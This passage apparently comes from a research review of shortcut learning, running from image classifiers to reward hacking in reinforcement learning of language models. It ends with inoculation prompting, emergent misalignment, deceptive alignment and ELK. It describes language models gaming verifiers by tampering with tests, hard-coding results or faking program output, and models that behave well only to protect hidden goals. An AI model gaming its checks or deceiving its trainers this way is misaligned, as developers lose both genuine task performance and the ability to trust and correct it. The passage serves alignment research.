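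On the standard set, last-layer retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. On the blond-hair task used to test spectral decoupling, where the shortcut is gender, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points in both cases, because the shortcuts help on typical images. The gains were smaller for text. On the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

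In Qiu and colleagues' parity networks, the last layer's weights on the core neurons were on average 1.6 times as large as those on the shortcut neurons before retraining. After retraining on data where the shortcut was useless, the ratio was 57.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether training methods designed to resist shortcuts produce better features. One such method minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. On Waterbirds it scored 90.6% on the worst group, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, it scored 90% and ordinary training scored 91.1%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after this retraining. Most of the specialised methods' usual advantage therefore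 came from weighting the features differently.

However, all of these networks had first trained on other data. Qiu and colleagues report that in pretrained networks, a new last layer can often recover the core feature from the outset. Networks that started from random weights failed to learn the core feature of Waterbirds at all, but that may be because the dataset is small, not because of the backgrounds. The Waterbirds results show that a shortcut can mask features a network already has, but they are weak evidence about whether it slows the learning of new ones. The stacked images are better evidence on that question because Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on them from scratch.

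Sometimes the preference for a shortcut originates before the last layer. When an object's shape and texture suggest different answers, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34% by retraining the last layer on images with the original textures removed. A network trained entirely on such images follows the shape 81.4% of the time.

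### Images made to be unlearnable

Some researchers create shortcuts on purpose, to stop other people from training on their images. They give each image a pattern, usually too faint to see, that helps predict its class. A network trained on this "unlearnable" dataset does well on it but badly on clean images.

*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) shows that a network's outputs can closely follow the patterns. With one kind of pattern, a network classified every new test image correctly when each carried the pattern for its own class. Accuracy fell to 0% when each image carried the pattern for a different class, and was 10.4%, about chance for ten classes, with random patterns.

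Some networks had learned useful image features that their outputs did not use, even though those scores suggest they had learned nothing about the images. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested this by retraining the last layer on 5,000 clean images. They did the same with an untrained network as a control, because even random features carry some information about an image. The untrained network reached 35.97% accuracy, and networks trained on six of the eleven unlearnable datasets beat it by more than ten points.

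The highest score was 69.99%, but the patterns in that dataset were made from features that networks normally use to recognise objects. A more informative result is the 66.79% reached by a network trained with random noise patterns, one for each class. This network learned useful features before the shortcut. Its accuracy on clean images rose early in training and then fell to chance as it came to rely on the shortcut, and the features themselves got worse with further training. A shortcut can therefore also displace a better solution that the network has already begun to learn, much as memorising replaced in-context learning in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

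One dataset seems to have prevented any useful learning. Its patterns, again one for each class, were designed to minimize the training loss. The retrained network scored 34.09%, slightly worse than the untrained one. This is what we would expect from gradient starvation, since such patterns leave very little error to learn from.

A removal experiment supports the view that the patterns were the cause. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the altered images and subtracted the directions it relied on. Networks trained on the resulting images could learn to classify clean images if the original patterns had been the same for every image in a class. But the method depends on the shortcut being linear, and some shortcuts are not linear. In one of the other datasets, the patterns still worked as a shortcut even though a linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of them, compared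 with 53.88% of clean images.

### More data, smaller batches and counterexamples

Marty and colleagues' compression theory predicts how much data a network needs before it relies on the core feature rather than the shortcut. They tested it with small networks trained to classify whether a handwritten digit was at least five. In one experiment, the digit's colour indicated the right answer 75% of the time and its shape always did. The networks relied on colour when the dataset was small and on shape when it was large.

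A network that relies on a cue with 75% accuracy needs about 0.81 bits per example to correct its errors, compared with about 0.08 bits at 99% accuracy. The theory therefore implies that the more reliable shortcut takes about ten times as much data to displace, if the core feature is perfect and all else is equal. Marty and colleagues varied the features' reliability and complexity, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. They measured a feature's complexity by adding up the extra loss a network incurs while learning it.

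Each dataset size had its own newly trained network, so the results show which feature a new network comes to rely on, not whether a trained network later switches to another. Networks trained on larger datasets also took more training steps per pass through the data. Some of the apparent effect of dataset size could therefore come from the extra steps, which gave the networks more time to learn a feature that is learned late.

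Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that batch size matters too. They treat the training examples as players in a game. Each example's strategy is to strengthen either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the core feature, and its payoff is how much the resulting update lowers its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and players occasionally switch strategies at random. In this model, training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut in the long run, while training on small batches favours the core feature.

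Their experiments on coloured digits showed effects in the same direction. The networks relied mostly on colour early in training and on shape later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it, even though the noise carried no information about the class. The theory assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features. The neurons reported by Qiu and colleagues give that assumption some support, but because of it, the theory can't explain why a network might never begin to learn a core feature.

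In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a shortcut after a network had learned it. They first trained the network on ordinary photographs of ten kinds of object, then continued training with a small square marker on every automobile. To measure the network's reliance on the marker, they added it to test images of other objects. This changed the prediction for 33.5% of the images, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never trained on the marker.

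Next they trained the network on counterexamples. Half were correctly labelled images of other objects with the marker, and half were images of automobiles without it. Sensitivity to the marker fell to about 0.101, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. They also trained a control group of networks on the same images with no markers. Sensitivity fell by 0.087 in the control group, compared with 0.234 after training on the counterexamples, so more than a third of this drop may have come from further training on correctly labelled images without the shortcut.

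The correction was partial, since the network was still about eight times as sensitive to the marker as one that had never learned it. The network had also been trained on ordinary automobiles before the marker appeared, so its quick recovery is evidence that a shortcut can be reversed when the core feature was learned first. A network that had the shortcut from the start might need much more correction.

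The correction also required knowing about the marker, and a perfect shortcut is hard to notice when the validation images share it. Zhang and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been imaged from the front and every healthy one from the back. The network scored 97.9% on validation images selected the same way. When they swapped the views, its accuracy fell to about 40%.

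## Reward hacking in reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own attempts at each problem rather than from a fixed set of answers. A program called a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by getting code past its tests without solving the problem. The more a model hacks, the fewer genuine solutions it writes and can learn from. An image classifier, by contrast, sees the same photographs however much it relies on a shortcut, including any exceptions that could teach it the core feature.

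### How a head start grows

Suppose a model responds to a single problem in one of three ways: a hack with probability 0.10, a genuine solution with probability 0.02, or a failed attempt with probability 0.88. The hack and the genuine solution each earn a reward of 1, and the failed attempt earns 0. The model has a numerical preference for each response and converts these preferences into probabilities p using softmax, the exponential rule that classifiers apply to their logits.

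Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that following the gradient of the average reward changes each preference at the rate

p × (reward − average reward)

The average reward starts at 0.12, so the hack's preference grows at 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088 and the genuine solution's at 0.02 × 0.88 = 0.0176. Both responses earn the same reward, but the hack's preference grows five times as fast because the model tries it five times as often. Following the equations further gives:

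| Attempts that earn the reward | Hacks | Genuine solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (start) | 10% | 2% |
| 56% | 52% | 4% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.9% |

At first the hack and the genuine solution both become more common as failures become rarer, and the genuine solution doubles its share. The hack then displaces the genuine solution, even though the preference for the genuine solution never falls. Once every attempt earns the reward, the average reward is 1 and all the growth rates are zero, whatever the mix of hacks and genuine solutions, so the signal disappears much as it does in gradient starvation.

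Without the hack, and with its 10% added to the failures, the genuine solution reaches 50% after a time of 28 and 99% after a time of 82, where time is again steps multiplied by learning rate. With the hack available, the model earns the reward on 99% of its attempts sooner, after a time of 61, but hardly any of those attempts are genuine. More training only raises the odds of the hack relative to the genuine solution, so in this example the hack blocks the genuine solution. If the genuine solution instead started at 0.10 and the hack at 0.02, the genuine solution would crowd out the hack.

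Trainers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Li and colleagues restate a known result that the best possible outcome under this penalty preserves the starting odds between two equally rewarded responses. In this example, the hack would then make up 83% of the successful attempts and the genuine solution 17%, the same five-to-one ratio as at the start. In practice, the penalty is often weak or absent, and training takes small steps that may not reach that optimum.

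Many language models train with group-relative scoring, in which the model writes several attempts at the same problem and each attempt gets the score

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt scores 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. If 15 pass, each scores 0.26 and the one failure scores −3.87. If all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is true whether the attempts are genuine solutions, hacks or a mixture.

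Sampling makes it even harder for a rare solution to catch up. When genuine solutions make up 2% of attempts, 72% of groups of 16 samples contain none, and at 0.9% this rises to 87%.

### A head start from a few bad examples

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting point matters in *Countdown-Code*. Their task is a number puzzle posed as a small programming job, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The training reward depends on a test that the model can interfere with. The researchers also recorded the true reward, which is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle, but didn't use it for training.

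Of eight models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights, two learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they could use the same loophole. Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues also tried fine-tuning models on about 15,600 worked answers from a stronger model, of which roughly 190 (about 1.2%) were hacks. Several models that had not learned to hack before now did, and two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked.

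True reward levelled off in the two models that had needed no bad examples, around the time they began hacking, and fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B hacked on 96% of puzzles, so it solved at most 4%. When the researchers deleted the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, the same model rarely hacked, and its true reward rose to about 0.78. The loophole was equally available in both runs, so the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning made the difference.

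A higher share of hacks in the fine-tuning data also made models start hacking sooner. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three began hacking later with 5% than with the higher shares. All these results are consistent with the three-response example, where a hack that the model almost never tries hardly becomes more common while genuine solutions earn the reward.

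### Verifiers with consistent mistakes

A model can hack its reward without tampering, by learning to trigger a mistake that the verifier makes every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model and a 7-billion-weight OLMo model to add and subtract decimal numbers. They built specific errors into an otherwise accurate verifier and compared the results with training on the accurate one. This is an unusually clean removal experiment because the problems and the starting model stay the same and only the reward changes.

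Rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning, as did moderate random errors. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, while the OLMo model found a way to confuse the program that detected the language. Both models took longer but still improved.

Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the models soon learned to give close answers. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly all their wrong answers, so almost every attempt earned the reward, and learning stalled well below the level reached with an accurate verifier. Group-relative scoring should have this effect when whole groups pass. The stall also fits the definition of blocking, at least for the 500 steps of training, since the same models learned the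 task with the accurate verifier.

In another version, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Performance again levelled off too low when this was a polite opening word. It fell almost to zero when the word was associated with programming, because the models began to write code with made-up output instead of doing the sums.

To find out what made the difference, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment on the OLMo model with about 60 three-word phrases. They calculated each phrase's conditional advantage, the average score an accurate verifier would give to the attempts containing it. Phrases that were common at the start and tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse. Phrases that tended to appear in right answers led to a plateau, even if fairly rare at first. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers faded away and did little harm.

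The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, allowing only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, probably because they learned to err in one direction. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same three outcomes as the smaller models: delay, plateau and collapse.

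### Hacks that work on many problems

The three-response example has only one problem, but a real model uses the same weights for every problem, so a hack that is rewarded on one can spread to others. Li and colleagues studied this with a transformer of about 100,000 weights, small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. It learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers kept the number of accepted errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

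Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced this proportion to 2.5%, and the model got 97.4% of the problems right. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the proportion ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84.0%. The ten runs with the same wrong answer varied a lot, and one run with a very high proportion raised the average. With a learning rate three times as high, the proportion grew in all ten runs with the same wrong answer, by 60 percentage points on average, but still fell when the wrong answers were different.

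Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues show that the wrong answer becomes more likely relative to the right one if the weighted share of problems where it is accepted is higher than the model's current pass rate. The weights reflect how often the model gives the wrong answer on each problem and how strongly learning on one problem affects another. Because the pass rate rises during training, a hack can become more common early on and less common later.

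To check that the shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems with the same accepted error then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 problems had one wrong answer in common, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy.

The researchers also compared two repairs to a faulty verifier. One removed a single error that all the problems shared, and the other removed the same number of errors scattered across them. Removing the shared error gave accuracy 8 points higher at one learning rate and 38 points higher at another. In the studies by Li and colleagues and by Egashira and colleagues, the number of verifier errors was not enough to predict the damage.

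The researchers planted the wrong answers in these experiments, and whether an error grew or shrank depended partly on the learning rate. Li and colleagues suggest that interfering with the tests is like the shared error, because it works on every programming problem, while a gap in one problem's tests is like a separate error. They haven't tested this on a language model.

### When hacking takes over

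Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs to find out what determines when hacking takes over. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights on programming problems with one of two loopholes. One let the model influence its own tests. The other gave full reward to code that handled only the examples in the problem statement. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

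The hacking rate before training didn't determine when hacking took off. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to get there, and some that hardly hacked at first found the hack and amplified it quickly. Runs with identical settings also gave different results. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median onset of five more with the same settings, the prediction was off by 24% on average.

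SimHack, their simulator, did better. For each problem, it tracks the probability of a correct solution, a hack or anything else, and it estimates from real runs how success on one problem changes the probabilities on the others. Fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model with an average error of 11.3% across eight combinations of settings. It also estimates which problems spread hacking the most. These weren't simply the problems with the most common kind of failure, which is further evidence that the overall hacking rate omits important information.

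Reward hacking began earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. Deng and colleagues note that more attempts make a rare hack easier to discover. A hack that the model writes once in a hundred attempts appears in 15% of groups of 16 attempts and 47% of groups of 64. But more attempts also make a rare genuine solution easier to discover, so this can't be the whole explanation. They also measure onset in training steps, and a step with 64 attempts per problem uses four times as much data as a step with 16.

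Hacking began earlier when training started with the easy problems than with many other orders. This seems to conflict with the finding of Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, that easier problems reduce hacking. They trained the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on programming problems with a loophole. All of their runs on a hard set of problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Making the runs on the easier set twice as long changed the results only slightly, so the easier problems apparently did more than postpone the hacking.

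The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on how often genuine attempts succeed while the hack is spreading. Easier problems raise that success rate throughout training. An easy-first order raises it early, but genuine solutions become rare once the hard problems arrive, so they compete only weakly with the hack. Deng and colleagues propose this explanation for their own result.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the role of competition more directly by training two models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems where the model could interfere with the tests. Both models tried this from the first training steps but mostly failed, because they couldn't pass even their own versions of the tests. After about ten steps they turned to solving the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to hacking, this time with a method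 that worked. Wu and Tang suspect that trying to solve the problems taught the models something that improved the hack.

They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, which weakened the reinforcement of genuine solutions without changing the loophole or the problems. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did.

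Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four problem orders that it predicted would delay hacking, then tested them in real training. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the proportion of attempts that solved the problem honestly was 4.7% higher in relative terms. However, they measured this proportion before onset, so the models with later onset had had more time to practise honestly. The improvement is a good reason to delay hacking, but it doesn't show how hacking affects a model's ability.

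### Lost ability or changed behaviour

A model that stops solving problems may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but not be using it. The true reward in Countdown-Code can't distinguish these cases, because an attempt that hacks counts as a failure to solve the puzzle. A model that could solve every puzzle but hacked on all of them would get a true reward of zero.

A better test is to close the loophole after training. Wu and Tang did this with models trained with and without it, testing them on new LeetCode problems like the ones in training and on two other programming benchmarks.

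| Model | Benchmark | Trained with the loophole | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | LeetCode | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | HumanEval | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | MBPP | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LeetCode | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MBPP | 40.2% | 42.2% |

The models trained with the loophole did worse on every benchmark, so the harm extended beyond their behavior while hacking was possible. They could still program, though, since they kept most of their performance on HumanEval and MBPP. The much larger relative drop on LeetCode could be partly habit. Once a hack works, the reward no longer depends on the quality of the accompanying solution, so a model may keep writing careless solutions to familiar-looking problems even when it can no longer hack. The scores don't show how much performance, if any, the models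 lost compared with before training.

Wong and colleagues made that comparison in runs where they penalised the model whenever a monitor detected hacking. Most of those runs still ended in hacking. With the loophole closed, the models performed slightly better or slightly worse than before training, depending on the monitor, and much worse than models trained without the loophole. This looks more like a failure to gain new ability than a loss of existing ability, although the penalties may also have affected learning.

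Egashira and colleagues also gave each model 16 attempts at every question. A model that can still do the sums, but unreliably, should get at least one attempt right.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, any of 16 | OLMo, one attempt | OLMo, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21% | 86% | 16% | 76% |
| Accurate | 86% | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69% | 87% | 54% | 70% |
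| Accepts a polite opening word | 64% | 90% | 54% | 83% |
| Accepts a programming-related word | 0.6% | 4% | 2% | 21% |

The Qwen models that stalled could still find almost as many right answers in 16 attempts as the one trained with the accurate verifier, so they mostly lacked consistency. Before training, making Qwen's sampling less random was enough to raise its single-attempt score from 21% to 53%, so much of the benefit of accurate training was also consistency. The shortfall was larger for OLMo. After training with the verifier that accepted near misses, it found fewer right answers in 16 attempts than it had before training.

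It is harder to judge whether the collapsed models could still do the sums another way. Sixteen attempts reveal little about this if the model writes made-up program output in nearly all of them. When Egashira and colleagues made the programming-related word work only 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. It had either kept much of its ability or relearned it quickly.

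Using the accurate verifier once every ten steps was also enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept the hack and combined it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty verifier accepted all their answers and they learned only from the accurate checks. A hack and the intended algorithm can therefore coexist in the same answer, as long as part of the training still depends on getting the answer right.

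In Countdown-Code, some of the hacking clearly depended on the prompt. In inoculation prompting, researchers instruct a model to use the loophole during training and remove the instruction afterwards. Models trained this way hacked on nearly every puzzle in training and almost never at test time. None of these studies closed the loophole for a model that had been hacking for a long time and then tested whether it learned the task more slowly than a model that had never hacked. That comparison would show more directly how much the hacking had reduced the model's ability.

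## Training for intended behaviour when a proxy is cheap

Reward hacking is one case of a broader concern in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers often can't reward the intended behaviour directly, so they reward a proxy for it, such as passing a set of tests or pleasing a human rater. A model that learns only to satisfy the proxy has learned a partial solution. If such solutions block better ones, developers need to make easy proxies unavailable from the start of training, but if they only cause a delay, longer training might be enough.

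### The argument that the proxy wins

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can learn to follow the proxy early, before it can do what its trainers intend.
2. Following the proxy earns nearly all the reward.
3. Training tends to keep the solutions it finds early.
4. The model therefore never learns the intended behaviour.

The first premise often holds in small networks, but there are exceptions. Qiu and colleagues' staircase networks learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, and most of Khalifa and colleagues' language models didn't learn to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

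The word "nearly" in the second premise matters a lot. In theory, a perfect shortcut comes close to blocking the model from learning the core feature, while a shortcut with exceptions only delays it, unless the model can memorise the exceptions.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. A model can learn the intended behaviour without using it, as Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifier did. In that case, trainers only have to change which behaviour the model uses.

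### Whether the route matters

The third premise is the most disputed. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, treated two accounts of training as plausible because there was so little evidence about what training favours. Under high path dependence, the finished model depends strongly on the route training took, while under low path dependence, training produces much the same model whatever the route.

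Hubinger's concern was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. If path dependence is high, whether this happens depends on the order of events in training. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* recounts that the model first acquires a proxy goal, and training then improves both that goal and the model's understanding of the world. If the goal becomes accurate first, the model ends up with the intended goal. If the model first works out how its training operates, it may start behaving well to protect the proxy goal, and because it then gets full reward, training no longer corrects that goal. If path dependence is low, the order does not matter, and the outcome depends on which kind of finished model training favours overall, perhaps because it is simpler.

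Experiments on smaller models give each view some support. When Varma and colleagues continued training on a small enough dataset, their networks lost a rule they had fully learned. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the early training data determined whether in-context learning appeared for a while or not at all, but the networks ended up memorising either way. Both results suggest that a network's final behaviour does not depend on what it learned earlier. But whether one of Khalifa and colleagues' models ended up hacking depended on whether its earlier fine-tuning data contained a few hacks, even though the reward was the same.

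The path training takes seems to matter most when the objective doesn't distinguish between the solutions. For example, when a hack and a genuine solution earn the same reward, which one takes over depends on how likely each was at the start. In Varma and colleagues' networks, by contrast, weight decay kept favouring one solution.

Low path dependence can be a problem, because if training favours the proxy overall, the model will end up using it even if it learned the intended behaviour first. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem of this kind. One model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show if an AI system carries out a plan. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The prediction model may represent the tampering internally, and the developers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what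 is really happening.

A reporter could learn to translate the prediction model's internal information into true answers, or it could learn to predict what a human watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. Christiano and his co-authors call these the direct translator and the human simulator. Where humans can judge the situation correctly, the two give identical answers, so both minimise the training loss and more training of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Where the human labels are wrong, the simulator scores better. *ELK prize results*, in which the Alignment Research Center assessed proposed solutions, also considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. A training process that favours simple or fast solutions would then prefer the simulator, even if the reporter learned to translate first.

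If the path of training affects the final solution, trainers should take most care early on. They can remove hacks from the first fine-tuning data, order the problems to delay hacking, as Deng and colleagues did, and inspect the model during training. If the path doesn't matter, the benefits of these measures will fade, and trainers have to change which solution scores best at the end. They can do this by repairing the reward, adding examples where the proxy and the intended behaviour disagree, or penalising something the proxy relies on. Adding such examples early makes sense in either case.

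### Companion models

A remedy can change which behaviour a model uses, as last-layer retraining does, or it can help the model learn the intended behaviour, as hiding tokens did in path-finding and an auxiliary target did in multiplication. A fall in the unwanted behaviour is evidence only that the model has changed which behaviour it uses. To show that a remedy helped the model learn the intended behaviour, researchers also have to compare its performance on the intended task with that of a model trained on the same data without the remedy.

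Several remedies add something outside the model to account for the shortcut during training, then remove that addition afterwards. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer proposed an early version in 2019. They first trained a companion model that could use only a known bias. When the task was to answer questions about images, for example, the companion had no access to the image. They then froze the companion and trained the main model in combination with it, to encourage the main model to learn whatever the companion got wrong. At test time they used the main model alone.

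A short calculation shows what this can and can't do. Suppose a shortcut is right 95% of the time and the companion trusts it to exactly that extent. The companion then adds 2.94 to the margin on ordinary examples and subtracts 2.94 on exceptions. Before the main model has learned anything, the factor 1/(1 + exp(m)) is 0.05 on ordinary examples and 0.95 on exceptions. The pull on the main model's shortcut weight is

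0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

because the exceptions push it down exactly as hard as the other examples push it up. The main model has no reason to learn the shortcut. The pull towards the core feature is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

compared with 0.5 if there were no shortcut at all. This is 19% of the full pull, the same as for a network that has already learned the shortcut by itself. The companion keeps the shortcut out of the main model but doesn't restore the learning signal that the shortcut uses up. With a perfect shortcut and a fully confident companion, the main model would learn nothing.

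The method can also overcorrect. Once the main model has learned the core feature well, the best total contribution from the shortcut is only half of what the companion supplies, so the main model learns to treat the shortcut as slight evidence against the answer it suggests. Trainers also have to know the bias in advance to build the companion.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting, which Khalifa and colleagues used against hacking, replaces the companion with an instruction to misbehave that is present only during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals in general chat. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later chatted in English,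 still often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model chatted in Spanish with almost no capitalised answers.

Asking for a habit during training prevents the model from learning it as a default, because training changes the weights in proportion to how far the model's predictions are from the examples. Suppose the model would normally answer a question in Spanish one time in a thousand. A Spanish example then leaves a gap of 0.999 between the prediction and the target. If an instruction to answer in Spanish raises the probability to 95%, the gap is only 0.05, and training pushes the model towards Spanish about a twentieth as strongly. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more likely, so the model still learns them.

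Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching a Qwen model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training, so their effect depended on whether they made the model produce the trait, not on their wording.

They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the general bad behaviour on three datasets. After training, the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, possibly because the instruction described general malice rather than faulty code.

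The wanted and unwanted traits in these experiments are compatible, since a model can use capitals in any language. An easily learned proxy, however, competes with the intended behaviour to explain the same training signal. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a Llama model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 on data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. A model trained with an instruction to score ambiance reviews higher did much better on the test than one trained without it, and much better than the model before training. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

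This is some evidence that inoculation can help a model learn the intended behaviour. But the shortcut only narrowed the score to 3 or 4, and the model still had to read the review to choose between them. Part of the gain could also come from getting used to the rating scale.

Wichers and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen base model on programming answers that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. All the answers were hacks, so the model can't have learned from them how to solve the problems. But after training with two of the four inoculation instructions, it wrote more correct programs than before. The researchers attribute the gain to the model learning code syntax and how to follow instructions.

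In the same experiment, none of the instructions made the Qwen base model hack before fine-tuning, so by the surprise explanation they shouldn't have worked, but they did. The model may have learned to follow them early in fine-tuning. In the other four cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour tended to protect better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

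Small changes in wording can greatly weaken the effect. In a maths task where the training data encouraged the model to agree with the user, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

### Behaviour that comes back

The model may also learn to produce the unwanted behaviour only in contexts that resemble the training prompt. Testing it under a neutral prompt would then miss the behaviour. Unrelated instructions gave much less protection in both 2025 papers, so a difference between training and test prompts can't by itself explain the whole effect, though it might explain some of it. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment, although they had never used that prompt in training and it doesn't ask for general malice.

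*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured this leakage by testing inoculated models with prompts that nobody would expect to cause bad behaviour, including direct negations such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". The unwanted trait returned with these negations, with prompts that shared the inoculation prompt's structure or keywords, and with prompts about the subject of the training data.

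They instead supply the trait through weights that they can later remove. They first train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on data that shows only the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data with both wanted and unwanted traits. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. The method uses the same principle as the 2019 companion models, but the added part sits inside the network and can represent a general trait such as flattery or malice.

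An adapter also works for behaviour that no prompt can produce. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher that it couldn't write on request. They wanted it to learn to answer in French but not in cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French. The model probably already knew French, so the experiment mainly shows that it can pick up one habit from data where that habit always appears with another.

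Random weights of the same size had about as little effect as no adapter, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait was much less effective than one trained on the relevant trait. The source of the training data mattered less, since an adapter trained on one collection of text worked about as well on a second collection as one trained on that second collection.

Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more usually kept less of the wanted one. Across nine set-ups, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. Two variants with trainable gates, which adjust how strongly the adapter applies to each input, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. On average, the three adapter versions had better trade-offs than the other methods, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much.

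Leakage was also much lower. The plain adapter created no new triggers in three set-ups. The version that kept most of the wanted trait created several, but all were weaker than those created by prompting. An automated search for prompts that bring out harmful behaviour found none that worked better on models trained with the plain adapter than on the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence because a search can miss triggers.

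In reinforcement learning, the instruction also affects which attempts the model makes. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in a realistic training run. They also cite evidence that the instruction can lead the model to hack more during training. Khalifa and colleagues' inoculated models hacked so often in training that they got almost no practice at solving the puzzles. Inoculation may therefore limit the damage to the model's general behaviour while slowing its learning of the task.

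### Refusing the updates that lead to hacking

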